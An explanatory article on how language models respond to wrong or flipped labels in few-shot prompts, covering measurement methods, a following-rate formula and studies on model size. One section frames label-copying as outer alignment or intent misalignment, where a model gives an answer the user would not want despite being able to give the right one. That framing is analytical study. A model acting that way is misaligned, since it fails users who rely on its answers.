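# Language models that follow wrong labels in few-shot prompts

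## What it means for a model to follow wrong labels

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. People often give such a model a task by putting a few solved examples before the question, a format called a few-shot prompt. The examples are normally correct. If they are wrong, the model may still answer correctly or it may repeat the error, and researchers now corrupt the examples on purpose to find out which models repeat it. How to interpret the results depends a good deal on how these models come to answer questions.

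### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the basic training procedure described in lecture slides from Vassar College (2025), the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text. Gradient descent then reduces the error by changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in small steps. The correct next word is already in the text, so nobody has to supply the answers separately.

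The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave that token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11 at that position. A model that gave it 0.1 incurs about 2.30.

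The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so training has an imitation objective, which rewards a model for predicting what comes next in human text whether or not that text is correct. Accurate information still lowers the loss, because a model that encodes a lot about cinema or French grammar will predict many sentences better. This is why a model trained only on prediction can answer questions. But McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, that such models perform well on other tasks only insofar as the training objective happens to encourage it.

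A base model has had only this training. An instruction-tuned model, the kind behind the assistants most people use, is a base model that its developers have trained further to carry out requests. Wei and Zhou (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a post on Google's research blog, give a typical item from such training, which pairs a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great" with the answer "Positive". Other developers train on people's ratings of a model's output. The loss above therefore describes all of a base model's training but only the first stage of an instruction-tuned model's, so an argument from the loss to the behaviour is weaker for an instruction-tuned model.

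### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights. The standard account is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues gave the model an instruction, some solved examples, or both, and had it complete a new instance of the task by predicting what comes next. Each solved example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its label. They called the setting zero-shot when the prompt had an instruction but no demonstrations, one-shot when it had one demonstration, and few-shot when it had as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

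When a task has two possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", the model's answer is the label it gives the higher probability after the prompt. If $x$ is the question, $y$ a label and $D$ the demonstrations, the zero-shot answer is the $y$ with the highest $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the few-shot answer is the $y$ with the highest $p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$. The weights $\theta$ are the same in both, so any difference between the two answers comes from the text of $D$.

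Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether "learning" here means that a model picks up a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one that it saw in training. Two years later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave some support to the second possibility in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models and a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It mattered more that the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer. On that evidence, a demonstration might do little more than indicate which familiar task to perform, with the model relying on its earlier training for the rest.

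### Four film reviews with swapped labels

Suppose a prompt contains four short film reviews, each with a label, and then a fifth with no label. Someone has swapped all four labels. The middle column below is for the reader and is not in the prompt.

| Review | Opinion it expresses | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Tedious from the first scene to the last." | unfavourable | positive |
| "A warm, funny film with a superb cast." | favourable | negative |
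| "The best thriller I have seen in years." | favourable | negative |
| "Clumsy dialogue and a plot that goes nowhere." | unfavourable | positive |
| "I loved every minute and will see it again." | favourable | (left for the model) |

These are flipped labels, which means that every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The fifth review is plainly favourable. If it were lukewarm, a tester could not tell whether a model had followed the swap or misjudged the review.

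If the model answers "positive", its answer agrees with its semantic prior, the meaning it learned for the label in pretraining. In ordinary English, "positive" goes with praise. The prior depends on the particular word and can be strong. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which replacing the label "positive" with "great" could change accuracy by tens of percentage points, though either word names the class equally well.

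If the model answers "negative", its answer agrees with the label mapping, the rule from inputs to labels shown in the demonstrations. Here, the rule labels praise "negative" and complaints "positive". Swapping the labels makes the semantic prior and the label mapping lead to different answers, whereas with correct labels both lead to "positive" and a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it.

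A single prompt is still weak evidence. The last of the four demonstrations is labelled "positive", so a model that merely repeated the latest label would also answer "positive". McKenzie and colleagues found that some larger models strongly favoured the most recent answer on a set of repetitive algebra questions. A tester therefore needs to try many questions, with the demonstrations in varying order, before saying what a model does.

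The prompt does not settle which answer is right. The user may have mixed up two columns when exporting the reviews from a spreadsheet, and would want the model to answer "positive" despite the demonstrations. Or the user may work on a complaints desk where "positive" means that a complaint is present, as a positive medical test means that a disease is present. In that case the four labels are correct, and the fifth review should get "negative". The four demonstrations fit both explanations, and a base model has no other evidence unless the prompt adds an instruction.

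Test designers have sometimes treated departures from ordinary meaning as correct. In Redefine, a task that McKenzie and colleagues studied, each prompt gives a common symbol a new value, for instance setting π to 462, and then contains a question whose correct answer uses that value. A model that keeps using the usual value fails the task. Redefine states the new meaning outright, whereas the film-review prompt shows it only through examples.

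### A more able model with a lower score

Larger models usually do better on few-shot tasks, and Brown and colleagues found that few-shot performance rose faster with size than zero-shot performance did. Flipped labels disrupt this pattern. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports that larger models followed flipped labels while smaller ones mostly did not. The researchers flipped only the demonstration labels and scored every answer against the true label, so following the flipped labels counted as an error.

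When the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, a more able model can score lower than a less able one, and below chance. If a model classifies 80% of reviews correctly after ordinary demonstrations and follows the swap perfectly, it will score 20% after flipped ones, as Lu and colleagues explain. A model that could not tell positive reviews from negative ones would get about half the answers right by guessing. To score as low as 20%, a model must distinguish the two kinds of review fairly reliably and then give the opposite label.

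Researchers use the term inverse scaling for cases in which performance on a task gets worse as loss on the training objective improves. Whether a falling score counts as inverse scaling depends on the answer key. McKenzie and colleagues collected their tasks through a public contest and had people check a sample of the answers in each winning entry, because wrong keys would make inverse scaling too easy to produce. For example, a set of simple true-or-false questions with the answers switched in the key would almost certainly show it. In the film-review test, the key holds the true labels. People shown only the fifth review would surely agree with the key, but they might not if they had read the four demonstrations first.

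### Three readings of the same behaviour

On the capability reading, copying wrong labels shows a stronger ability to learn from context. The larger model extracts a rule from the demonstrations and applies it even when it contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. Lu and colleagues interpret their result this way, calling the behaviour "a form of true symbolic reasoning".

The objective reading is that a model copies wrong labels because it was trained to imitate text. A document that has mislabelled four reviews will probably mislabel the fifth, so "negative" is the better prediction for a positive review, and a model that gives it is doing what it was trained to do. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* about Codex, which wrote buggier code when its prompt contained subtle bugs.

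On the intent reading, the model has failed to infer what the user wanted. Someone who submits a rave review for classification presumably wants to learn that it is favourable, and four wrong labels are more likely a mistake than a deliberate request. This reading fits Chen and colleagues' definition of intent misalignment, in which a model gives one answer where the user would prefer another, even though it can give the preferred answer and can distinguish situations where the user wants one from situations where the user wants the other.

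### Why some would call it an outer alignment failure

The objective reading connects flipped labels to an older idea in AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the outer alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the objective that training optimises (in machine learning, the loss function) and the goal the programmers intended. Outer alignment fails when a system does well on its training objective but that objective differs from what people wanted. Inner alignment is a separate problem, concerning a trained model that itself searches for outputs by some criterion other than the loss.

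*Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize*, the post that launched the contest, adapts the definition to language models. A language model is outer aligned to the extent that doing well at next-word prediction results in desirable behaviour. If larger models predict text better but do worse at a task people care about, that is a reason to suspect the objective, because pursuing it more closely made the models worse at the task. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023), which tracks inverse scaling over the course of training, also treats it as a possible sign of a mismatch between how developers train models and what people use them for.

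In the example of the fifth film review, suppose that labels swapped consistently in human text nearly always stay swapped. When the next token in such a text is "negative", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, as before, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Gradient descent moves the weights towards the first model. A user who wanted the true sentiment gets the wrong answer from that model, and further training on the same kind of text would not help, because the objective favours the wrong answer.

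The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that models generalise from the broader pattern that documents tend to continue as they began, since lists of reviews with every label swapped must be rare on the internet. This seems plausible, but it does not follow from the loss function alone. The second is that the user wanted "positive", which is false for the complaints desk.

A commenter on the prize announcement raised a related objection, that an alignment failure has to be relative to a system's goal, and truthfulness is not GPT-3's goal. The commenter's example was that GPT-3 will readily complete a quotation from Otto von Bismarck about the attack on Pearl Harbor, and nobody faults it for that. Someone replied in partial agreement that one probably should not fault the model in such cases, but should fault the people who gave it the wrong objective or used it in a way they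 should not have.

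## Choosing how to corrupt the labels and how to score the answers

All three readings start from a measurement, and its result depends on which wrong labels the tester uses and what counts as following them. Researchers disagreed for more than a year about whether wrong labels matter at all, largely because they had made these choices differently.

### Kinds of corruption

The simplest corruption is to draw each demonstration's label at random from the possible labels. Random labels contain no rule for a model to follow, so they test only whether its answers depend on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. A drop in accuracy shows that they do. If accuracy holds, the model may be relying on its semantic prior, or it may be too weak at the task for any labels to make a difference.

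With two classes, about half of the random labels will be correct by chance, but the number varies from prompt to prompt. With 16 demonstrations, roughly one prompt in five will have at least 11 correct labels or at least 11 wrong ones. Some prompts therefore favour the ordinary mapping and others the flipped one, and averaging over many prompts hides this variation.

A tester can fix the number instead. Min and colleagues kept the correct label on a chosen percentage of the demonstrations and gave each of the others a wrong label at random. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, ran this procedure at several percentages and fitted a straight line to the results,

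$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. They call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.3 means that accuracy drops by 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that the tester corrupts. Results from the middle of the line are hard to interpret because the demonstrations contradict each other there. A model that moves towards chance may be unsure which mapping applies, or it may be treating the labels as noise.

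Flipping every label removes the contradiction and is the most direct way to test whether a model will override the ordinary meaning of a label.

With three or more classes, a prompt can make every label wrong without showing a consistent new rule. If a tester gives each neutral sentence a wrong label at random, some will be marked "positive" and others "negative", so the prompt rules out one answer without showing which to give instead. Permuting the labels avoids this by always giving a class the same other label. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) rotated the labels in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. In AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, they labelled world stories "sports", sports stories "business", business stories "science and technology", and science and technology stories "world". They point out that on a scale of negative,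 neutral and positive, rotation is harder for a model than inversion, because inversion leaves "neutral" with its usual meaning.

Unrelated labels, such as foo and bar, show whether a model can learn a mapping when no semantic prior opposes it. Labels with no associations are surprisingly hard to find. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that even "0" is associated with the negative class, so they assigned symbols to classes at random for each prompt. They also removed any wording that named the task. A model that still beats chance under these conditions must be using the pairs of inputs and labels. But a model that succeeds with foo and bar may still fall back on the usual meanings when the labels are "positive" and "negative", so tests with flipped labels are still needed.

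### Number, balance and order of the demonstrations

Many of these studies used 16 demonstrations, a convenient number with no special justification. Kossen and colleagues instead measured performance at every number from zero up to the most that the model could read, using a method that takes little compute. Because a model predicts every token of a prompt, it predicts each label based on the earlier demonstrations. By collecting these predictions, a tester gets results for zero to 49 demonstrations from a single pass over a prompt of 50. Each prediction is for a different input, so the tester needs to average over many prompts.

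Class imbalance in the demonstrations can produce behaviour that looks like label-following. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favours the most frequent answer in the prompt, a tendency they call majority label bias. If 80% of the demonstrations are labelled "no", flipping every label makes 80% of them "yes". A model that only repeats the more common label will then reverse its answers without having learned anything about the inputs.

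This seems to have happened in one of Yoo and colleagues' experiments, which tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 87 items from a dataset about racist hate speech. With correct labels, it scored 78.16% in all five runs, exactly the score for always giving the more common answer. With every label wrong, it averaged 22.07%, almost exactly the score for always giving the less common one. When they shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the link between inputs and labels but keeps the label counts, accuracy was again 78.16%. A change in label counts is enough to explain the whole 56-point drop.

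In two-class tasks, using equal numbers of demonstrations from each class keeps flipped labels from changing the label counts. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the demonstrations on several such datasets, the average sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a related model with 20 billion parameters. Drawing random labels uniformly also changes the counts in an unbalanced set. Min and colleagues found that drawing them in the dataset's true proportions reduced GPT-J's performance loss from 5.0 points to 3.5 under one of their two methods.

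Order can matter as much as the choice of demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four demonstrations from SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Changing only their order moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Part of the cause is a recency bias towards labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, the model predicted "negative" nearly 90% of the time. The variation remained high with 16 demonstrations. A tester should therefore vary the order, and use the same inputs in the same orders for the correct and flipped conditions. Because flipping also changes the last label, prompts should end equally often on each class.

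A run with no demonstrations at all shows how well the semantic prior does by itself. Yoo and colleagues use this zero-shot baseline in their ground-truth label effect ratio,

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

which estimates how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on their having the right labels. On SST-2, GPT-NeoX scored 74.54% with no demonstrations, 84.93% with random labels and 88.26% with correct ones. The ratio is 0.24, so random labels provided about three quarters of the benefit. For GPT-J the three scores were 75.46%, 53.58% and 90.25%, and the ratio is 2.48, which Yoo and colleagues' definition cuts down to 1. The cut hides an important fact, that random labels left GPT-J far worse off than no demonstrations at all.

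### What each score measures

Most studies report accuracy against the true labels. On a two-class test with flipped labels, this also gives the agreement with the demonstrated labels, since every wrong answer matches the flipped label. With more classes, a wrong answer may match the demonstrated label or some third label, so the two kinds of error must be counted separately. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) notes that a model could lose accuracy either by copying incorrect labels or by becoming confused and choosing at random. To distinguish these, it uses a permuted score, which is the share of answers that match the permuted label divided by the share expected from guessing. A score of 1 therefore means chance on any dataset. In its experiments, the permuted score rose steadily and had doubled after 40 demonstrations, which suggests copying. However, the highest possible score equals the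 number of classes, so datasets with many classes can dominate an average.

Calibrated accuracy corrects for a general lean towards one label. Zhao and colleagues measure the lean by putting an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the demonstrations. In their example the prompt held one negative and one positive film review, and GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", where an unbiased model would give 50%. They then divide each label's probability on a real question by its probability on the empty one, and choose the label with the largest result:

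$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p_\theta(y \mid D, x)}{p_\theta(y \mid D, \text{N/A})}$$

Suppose the model gives a real review 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative", so its ordinary answer is "positive". Dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the calibrated answer is "negative".

Calibration helps with corrupted labels because it can remove a model's lean towards one answer while leaving in place a rule that depends on the input. Yoo and colleagues found that it also made models less sensitive to wrong labels while generally improving accuracy, so calibrated results from one study aren't comparable with uncalibrated results from another. The estimate of the lean can also be wrong. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), the "N/A" method has this weakness on tasks with several sentences per item, and *Batch Calibration*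 (2023) offers a later method meant to address it.

Log likelihood takes into account how far apart the labels' probabilities are, as well as which label ranks highest, which is all that accuracy measures, calibrated or not. Log likelihood is the average log probability that the model gives each question's reference label, which equals the negative of the cross-entropy loss computed on the labels alone.

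Two models can both have an accuracy of 100% and still have different log likelihoods. If one gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on every question and the other gives it 0.55, their log likelihoods per question are −0.11 and −0.60. Guessing between two balanced classes gives −0.69, so the second model scores only slightly better than guessing. The score can be computed against the true label or the demonstrated one, and a report has to state which.

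Kossen and colleagues report log likelihood together with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. When the true label has a low likelihood, high entropy means the model is unsure, while low entropy means it is confident in another label, as it would be if it had fully adopted the flipped mapping.

Label probabilities are easy to get wrong because labels and tokens do not always match. LLaMa's tokenizer, for example, splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive". Kossen and colleagues score only the first piece, after checking that the model almost always completes the word. With the label already in the prompt, LLaMa-7B gave the second piece a probability of 0.9998. The researchers also warn that some tokenizers merge the space before a label into the label, and that mishandling this space can seriously lower measured performance.

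### Estimating how often a model follows the flip

A model's accuracy after seeing flipped labels depends on how well it distinguishes the classes and how often it follows the flip. With two classes, we can separate these factors algebraically. Let $a$ be the probability that the model classifies an item correctly, and let $f$ be the "following rate", the share of questions on which it applies the flipped mapping instead of its semantic prior.

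On a share $1 - f$ of the questions the model answers from its semantic prior, and its answer matches the true label with probability $a$. On the remaining share $f$ it classifies the item and then gives the opposite label. That answer matches the true label only if the classification was mistaken, which has probability $1 - a$. Adding the two cases gives

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a) = a - f\,(2a-1)$$

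and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{a - \text{accuracy}}{2a - 1}$$

If $a = 0.8$ and the model fully follows the wrong labels, accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, the 20% in the earlier example. The table shows how the range of possible scores shrinks as classification gets worse.

| Correct classification ($a$) | Accuracy if the model never follows | Accuracy if it always follows | Error in $f$ from a 3-point error in accuracy |
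|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 3 points |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 5 points |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 15 points |

At $a = 0.5$ the model is guessing, so nobody can tell whether it has reversed its answers, and the formula divides by zero. Easy questions therefore give much better estimates than hard ones.

The derivation assumes that flipping the labels does not make the model worse at the underlying classification, so $a$ is the same after flipped demonstrations as after correct ones. It also assumes that the model is no more likely to follow the flip on questions that are hard for it. The formula can be badly misleading if flipping severely damages the classification. For example, a model with $a = 0.8$ that starts guessing will score 50%, and the formula will imply that it followed the flip half the time.

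Yoo and colleagues' results for GPT-J on SST-2 look like a real case of this. Accuracy was 90.25% with correct labels and 49.40% with every label flipped, which gives a following rate of 51%. They also report macro-F1, which averages scores over the classes and so penalises a model for ignoring one of them. With flipped labels, macro-F1 was 33.73. A model that gave the same answer to every question on a balanced test would score about 33, so GPT-J was probably doing nearly that. On the racist hate-speech data, the formula gives a following rate above 99% for a model that had apparently ignored the inputs.

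The result also depends on how the tester estimates $a$. GPT-NeoX scored 70.67% on SST-2 with flipped demonstrations. Taking $a$ from its score with correct demonstrations gives a following rate of 23%, and taking it from its zero-shot score gives 8%. Correct demonstrations seem the better choice because they show the model the same format and kind of text as the flipped ones.

Before trusting an estimate, a tester should check accuracy separately for each class, which will expose a model that gives every input the same answer. It also helps to run the same inputs with unrelated labels, such as foo and bar. If the model can still sort the reviews, unfamiliar labels alone have not destroyed its ability to classify them. With three or more classes, the formula no longer holds because a misclassified item can get any of several labels, so the permuted score is the better measure.

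### Why random labels seemed not to matter

Min and colleagues tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and scored each in two ways, which gave 12 combinations. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input. The channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. With 16 demonstrations, and 26 datasets for most of the models, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even demonstrations whose labels were all wrong were better than none. With MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot tasks, these all-wrong demonstrations preserved 92% of the benefit of using demonstrations in classification.

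The same paper reports some large exceptions. GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels on Financial Phrasebank, a set of business sentences labelled by sentiment. Several models using the direct method did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy. GPT-3, the largest model, was run on only six datasets.

Yoo and colleagues kept 16 demonstrations but mostly used the direct method, scored accuracy where Min and colleagues had used macro-F1 for classification, and added SST-2 and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer required. Across 17 classification datasets, sensitivity was as high as 0.309, a loss of about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. It was lowest on tasks the models could barely do, and it also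 fell with the channel method or a longer task description in the prompt.

The top figure of 0.815 came from a hate-speech dataset and is somewhat suspect. GPT-J's accuracy on that dataset fell from 80.48% with correct labels to 13.96% with wrong ones, but rose to 87.69% with shuffled ones. Label counts probably explain much of the fall. SST-2 is better evidence because its classes are balanced. Random labels reduced GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 from 90.25% to 53.58%, a far larger drop than any average drop in Min and colleagues' results.

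Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on newer models, LLaMa-2 and Falcon, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested nine classification tasks, averaging over 500 sets of demonstrations for each. They drew the random labels from the training data, which keeps the class proportions roughly intact. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood by a statistically significant amount. LLaMa-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On SST-2, its log likelihood fell by 0.51. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right label was about 40% lower.

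They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: the study did not measure probabilities, it stopped at 16 demonstrations, it included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and its models may have been close to guessing on some tasks. The last reason is well supported, since Min and colleagues concede it for several models. Model size and the number of demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation, because Yoo and colleagues found a large effect with a 6-billion-parameter model and 16 demonstrations.

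Scoring probabilities instead of answers partly changes the question, because a model given labels with no pattern ought to become less certain even if its answers stay the same. On SST-2, random labels lowered the log likelihood of every Falcon model, but only Falcon-40B lost much accuracy. A drop in log likelihood is enough to refute the claim that the model ignores the labels, but it doesn't show that a user would get a different answer, which is what Min and colleagues' finding was about.

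The choice of demonstrations also affects the result. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random from the training data. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) used the examples closest in meaning to each test question. With these examples, random labels cut performance sharply on almost every dataset checked, but not on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Perhaps a wrong label on a near-copy of the question affects the model more than one on an unrelated sentence.

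None of these experiments shows that a model can learn a relation it has never encountered, since sentiment and news topics are common on the internet. Kossen and colleagues tested this with a task built from their own private messages. They took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service, and removed 42 of poor quality, such as bare links and meeting notes. This left 58 from one author and 51 from the other. The demonstrations paired messages with their authors, and the model had to predict who wrote the next one.

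Always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time. Every model tested except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat this baseline, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with size and with more demonstrations. A model may have been trained on authorship puzzles, but it cannot have been trained on these two people's private messages, so it must have learned their habits from the prompt. The main weakness is that nobody else can repeat the test, because the researchers withheld the messages to protect privacy and to keep future models from training on them.

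### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Much of the disagreement comes down to the question that Brown and colleagues left open, whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognises a familiar one. Pan and colleagues set out to separate the two abilities, which they call task learning and task recognition. A model that sees film reviews in one place and the words "positive" and "negative" in another can recognise the task without noticing which label goes with which review. Formally, if only recognition is at work, then

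$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

so rearranging the labels among the inputs changes nothing. Task learning means picking up the label mapping itself from the pairs.

The experiments used random labels to test for recognition, unrelated labels to test for learning, and correct labels to see what a model does when it can use both. They covered 16 classification datasets, 8 to 32 demonstrations, and three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

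Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest models scored above chance, and a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with 8 demonstrations. Accuracy with unrelated labels started low and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with unrelated labels as with correct ones, but the largest LLaMA model did not. The rise with unrelated labels was steeper for sentiment classification than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

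On this account, Min and colleagues were mostly observing recognition. Pan and colleagues also found no significant gap in accuracy between correct and random labels when they used small models and 8 demonstrations. The gap widened in larger models because accuracy with correct labels kept improving while accuracy with random labels did not. So a wider gap in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean that random labels harm it more. Kossen and colleagues dispute the result for small models because they found a gap in log likelihood.

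Flipped labels make the two abilities conflict, since recognition leads to the true label and learning to the demonstrated one. If small models can do little besides recognise, they should keep giving the true labels, which fits the result of Wei and colleagues described earlier. Some evidence suggests that the two abilities also compete during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger.

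The two tests do not isolate the two abilities perfectly. A model that can learn from pairs may become less sure of its answers when random labels follow no rule, so the test would understate how well it recognises the task. With unrelated labels, a model might recognise sentiment as usual and attach new names to the classes it already has. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say one could call it an advanced form of task recognition. This explanation is less plausible for the Slack result, since no model learned a category for either author during pretraining.

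## Comparing models of different sizes

If task learning improves with model size, flipped labels should mislead larger models more often. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues tested this on models with roughly 350 million to 540 billion parameters. They concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior is "emergent", meaning that small models lack it and large enough ones have it. The effect they measured in the largest models is far too big to be noise, but the evidence that it emerges with size is much weaker, partly because few of their models differed only in size.

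### Five families of models

The study used seven classification tasks. SST-2, RTE, TREC and Financial Phrasebank were mentioned earlier. The others were SUBJ (whether a sentence is subjective or objective), QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) and ETHOS (hate speech). The researchers left TREC out of the flipped-label test because it has six classes, so that test used the other six tasks. The RTE prompts were too long for PaLM, Google's model family, so PaLM's flipped-label average should cover only five tasks, although a caption in the paper gives six.

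Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, so a two-class task had 32. The prompts showed only inputs and outputs and did not name the task. The researchers used 100 test questions per dataset and drew a new set of demonstrations for each question. They flipped a rising share of the demonstration labels, from none to all. At 50% the labels carry no information, and beyond that most of them follow the flipped mapping.

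| Family | Models | Parameters | Average accuracy with every label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 | about 350 million to 175 billion | around chance, never clearly below |
| InstructGPT | 5 | undisclosed | 22.5% for text-davinci-002 |
| Codex | 3 | undisclosed | well below chance for the largest |
| PaLM | 3 | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 31% at the lowest |
| Flan-PaLM (instruction-tuned PaLM) | 3 | 8, 62 and 540 billion | no lower than chance |

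With no labels flipped, larger models did better, as usual. As the share of flipped labels rose, the accuracy of the small models stayed fairly flat, while that of the large ones fell well below 50%. The steepest fall with published figures belongs to text-davinci-002, which went from 90.3% to 22.5%. Putting those scores into the following-rate formula gives

$$f = \frac{0.903 - 0.225}{2(0.903) - 1} \approx 0.84$$

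so the model applied the flipped mapping on about 84% of questions.

This is a rough estimate because the formula describes one task, and these scores are averages over six. Suppose a model classifies 95% of items correctly on one task, where it always follows the flip, and 75% on another, where it never does. Its true average following rate is 50%, but the formula applied to the averaged scores gives 64%. Models also occasionally gave an answer that was neither label. These answers are scored as errors, so the formula counts them as following the flip. Sampling error matters less, because with 600 test questions the standard error is below 2 points, compared with a fall of 68 points.

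For PaLM, the paper reports the low of 31% in its text but no matching score with correct labels. The formula still gives a lower bound on $f$. When the flipped score $s$ is below one half, $f$ is smallest for a model that classifies perfectly, where it equals $1 - s$. If the formula's assumptions hold, a PaLM model that scored 31% therefore followed the flipped labels on at least 69% of questions.

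The GPT-3 results are harder to interpret. Accuracy with flipped labels reached chance and went no lower, so Wei and colleagues describe the models as able to remove their semantic priors but unable to override them. However, a model would also score 50% if it followed the flipped labels on exactly half the questions, or if it gave the same answer every time on a balanced test. The largest GPT-3 model (davinci) was only at chance on QQP and RTE even with correct labels, so its flipped-label results on those two tasks are uninformative.

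SUBJ is the exception in the other direction, since accuracy on it fell for every model in every family, including the smallest. The researchers say they don't know why. Perhaps models have weaker priors for "subjective" and "objective" than for "positive" and "negative", because people seldom write the first two words next to sentences they describe. If so, whether a model follows flipped labels depends on the labels as well as the model.

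### Unrelated labels and linear classification

A model might fail to follow flipped labels because it cannot learn a mapping from the prompt, or because it learns the mapping but its semantic prior outweighs what it learned. Wei and colleagues ran a second set of experiments, with the labels replaced by "foo" and "bar", that helps distinguish these two explanations.

Small models lost more accuracy from this change than large ones did, and gained less from extra demonstrations. On some tasks, accuracy jumped abruptly with model size. With eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance on RTE, while PaLM-540B was well above it. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both RTE and ETHOS, while the largest exceeded 80% on both. On ETHOS, PaLM's jump came at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On SST-2, SUBJ, TREC and Financial Phrasebank, even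 small models could do better than chance with few demonstrations.

In the appendix results, text-curie-001, a medium-sized InstructGPT model, scored 94% on SST-2 with foo and bar as labels. When the labels were flipped sentiment words, its agreement with the demonstrated mapping was 74 points lower, or about 20%. So the model could learn which reviews went with which label, but it didn't apply a mapping that contradicted the usual meaning of the words. Even text-ada-001, the smallest model in that family, scored 80% with foo and bar.

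However, the small models were more sensitive to changes in the test data and the prompt wording. When the demonstrations came from SST-2 and the test questions from a different film-review dataset, text-ada-001 fell to 54%, while text-curie-001 fell only to 90%. Replacing "Input" and "Output" with terms such as "Review" and "Sentiment" lowered the smallest Codex model's accuracy on all three datasets tried, but barely affected the largest. Comparisons between sizes should therefore use a neutral template, or at least report results for more than one template.

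Two checks make it more likely that the models were using the meaning of the inputs. The largest Codex model did about as well with digits, letters or names of fruit as labels as it did with foo and bar. When the researchers replaced every word in the inputs with another random word from the prompt, even the largest models' accuracy fell to chance on nearly every dataset.

For a task with no ordinary language in it, they turned to linear classification. For each question they drew a random list of weights $w$ and a random point $p$, with $N$ whole-number coordinates each, and set a threshold $t = w \cdot p$. A point $x$ belongs to the positive class if

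$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N > t$$

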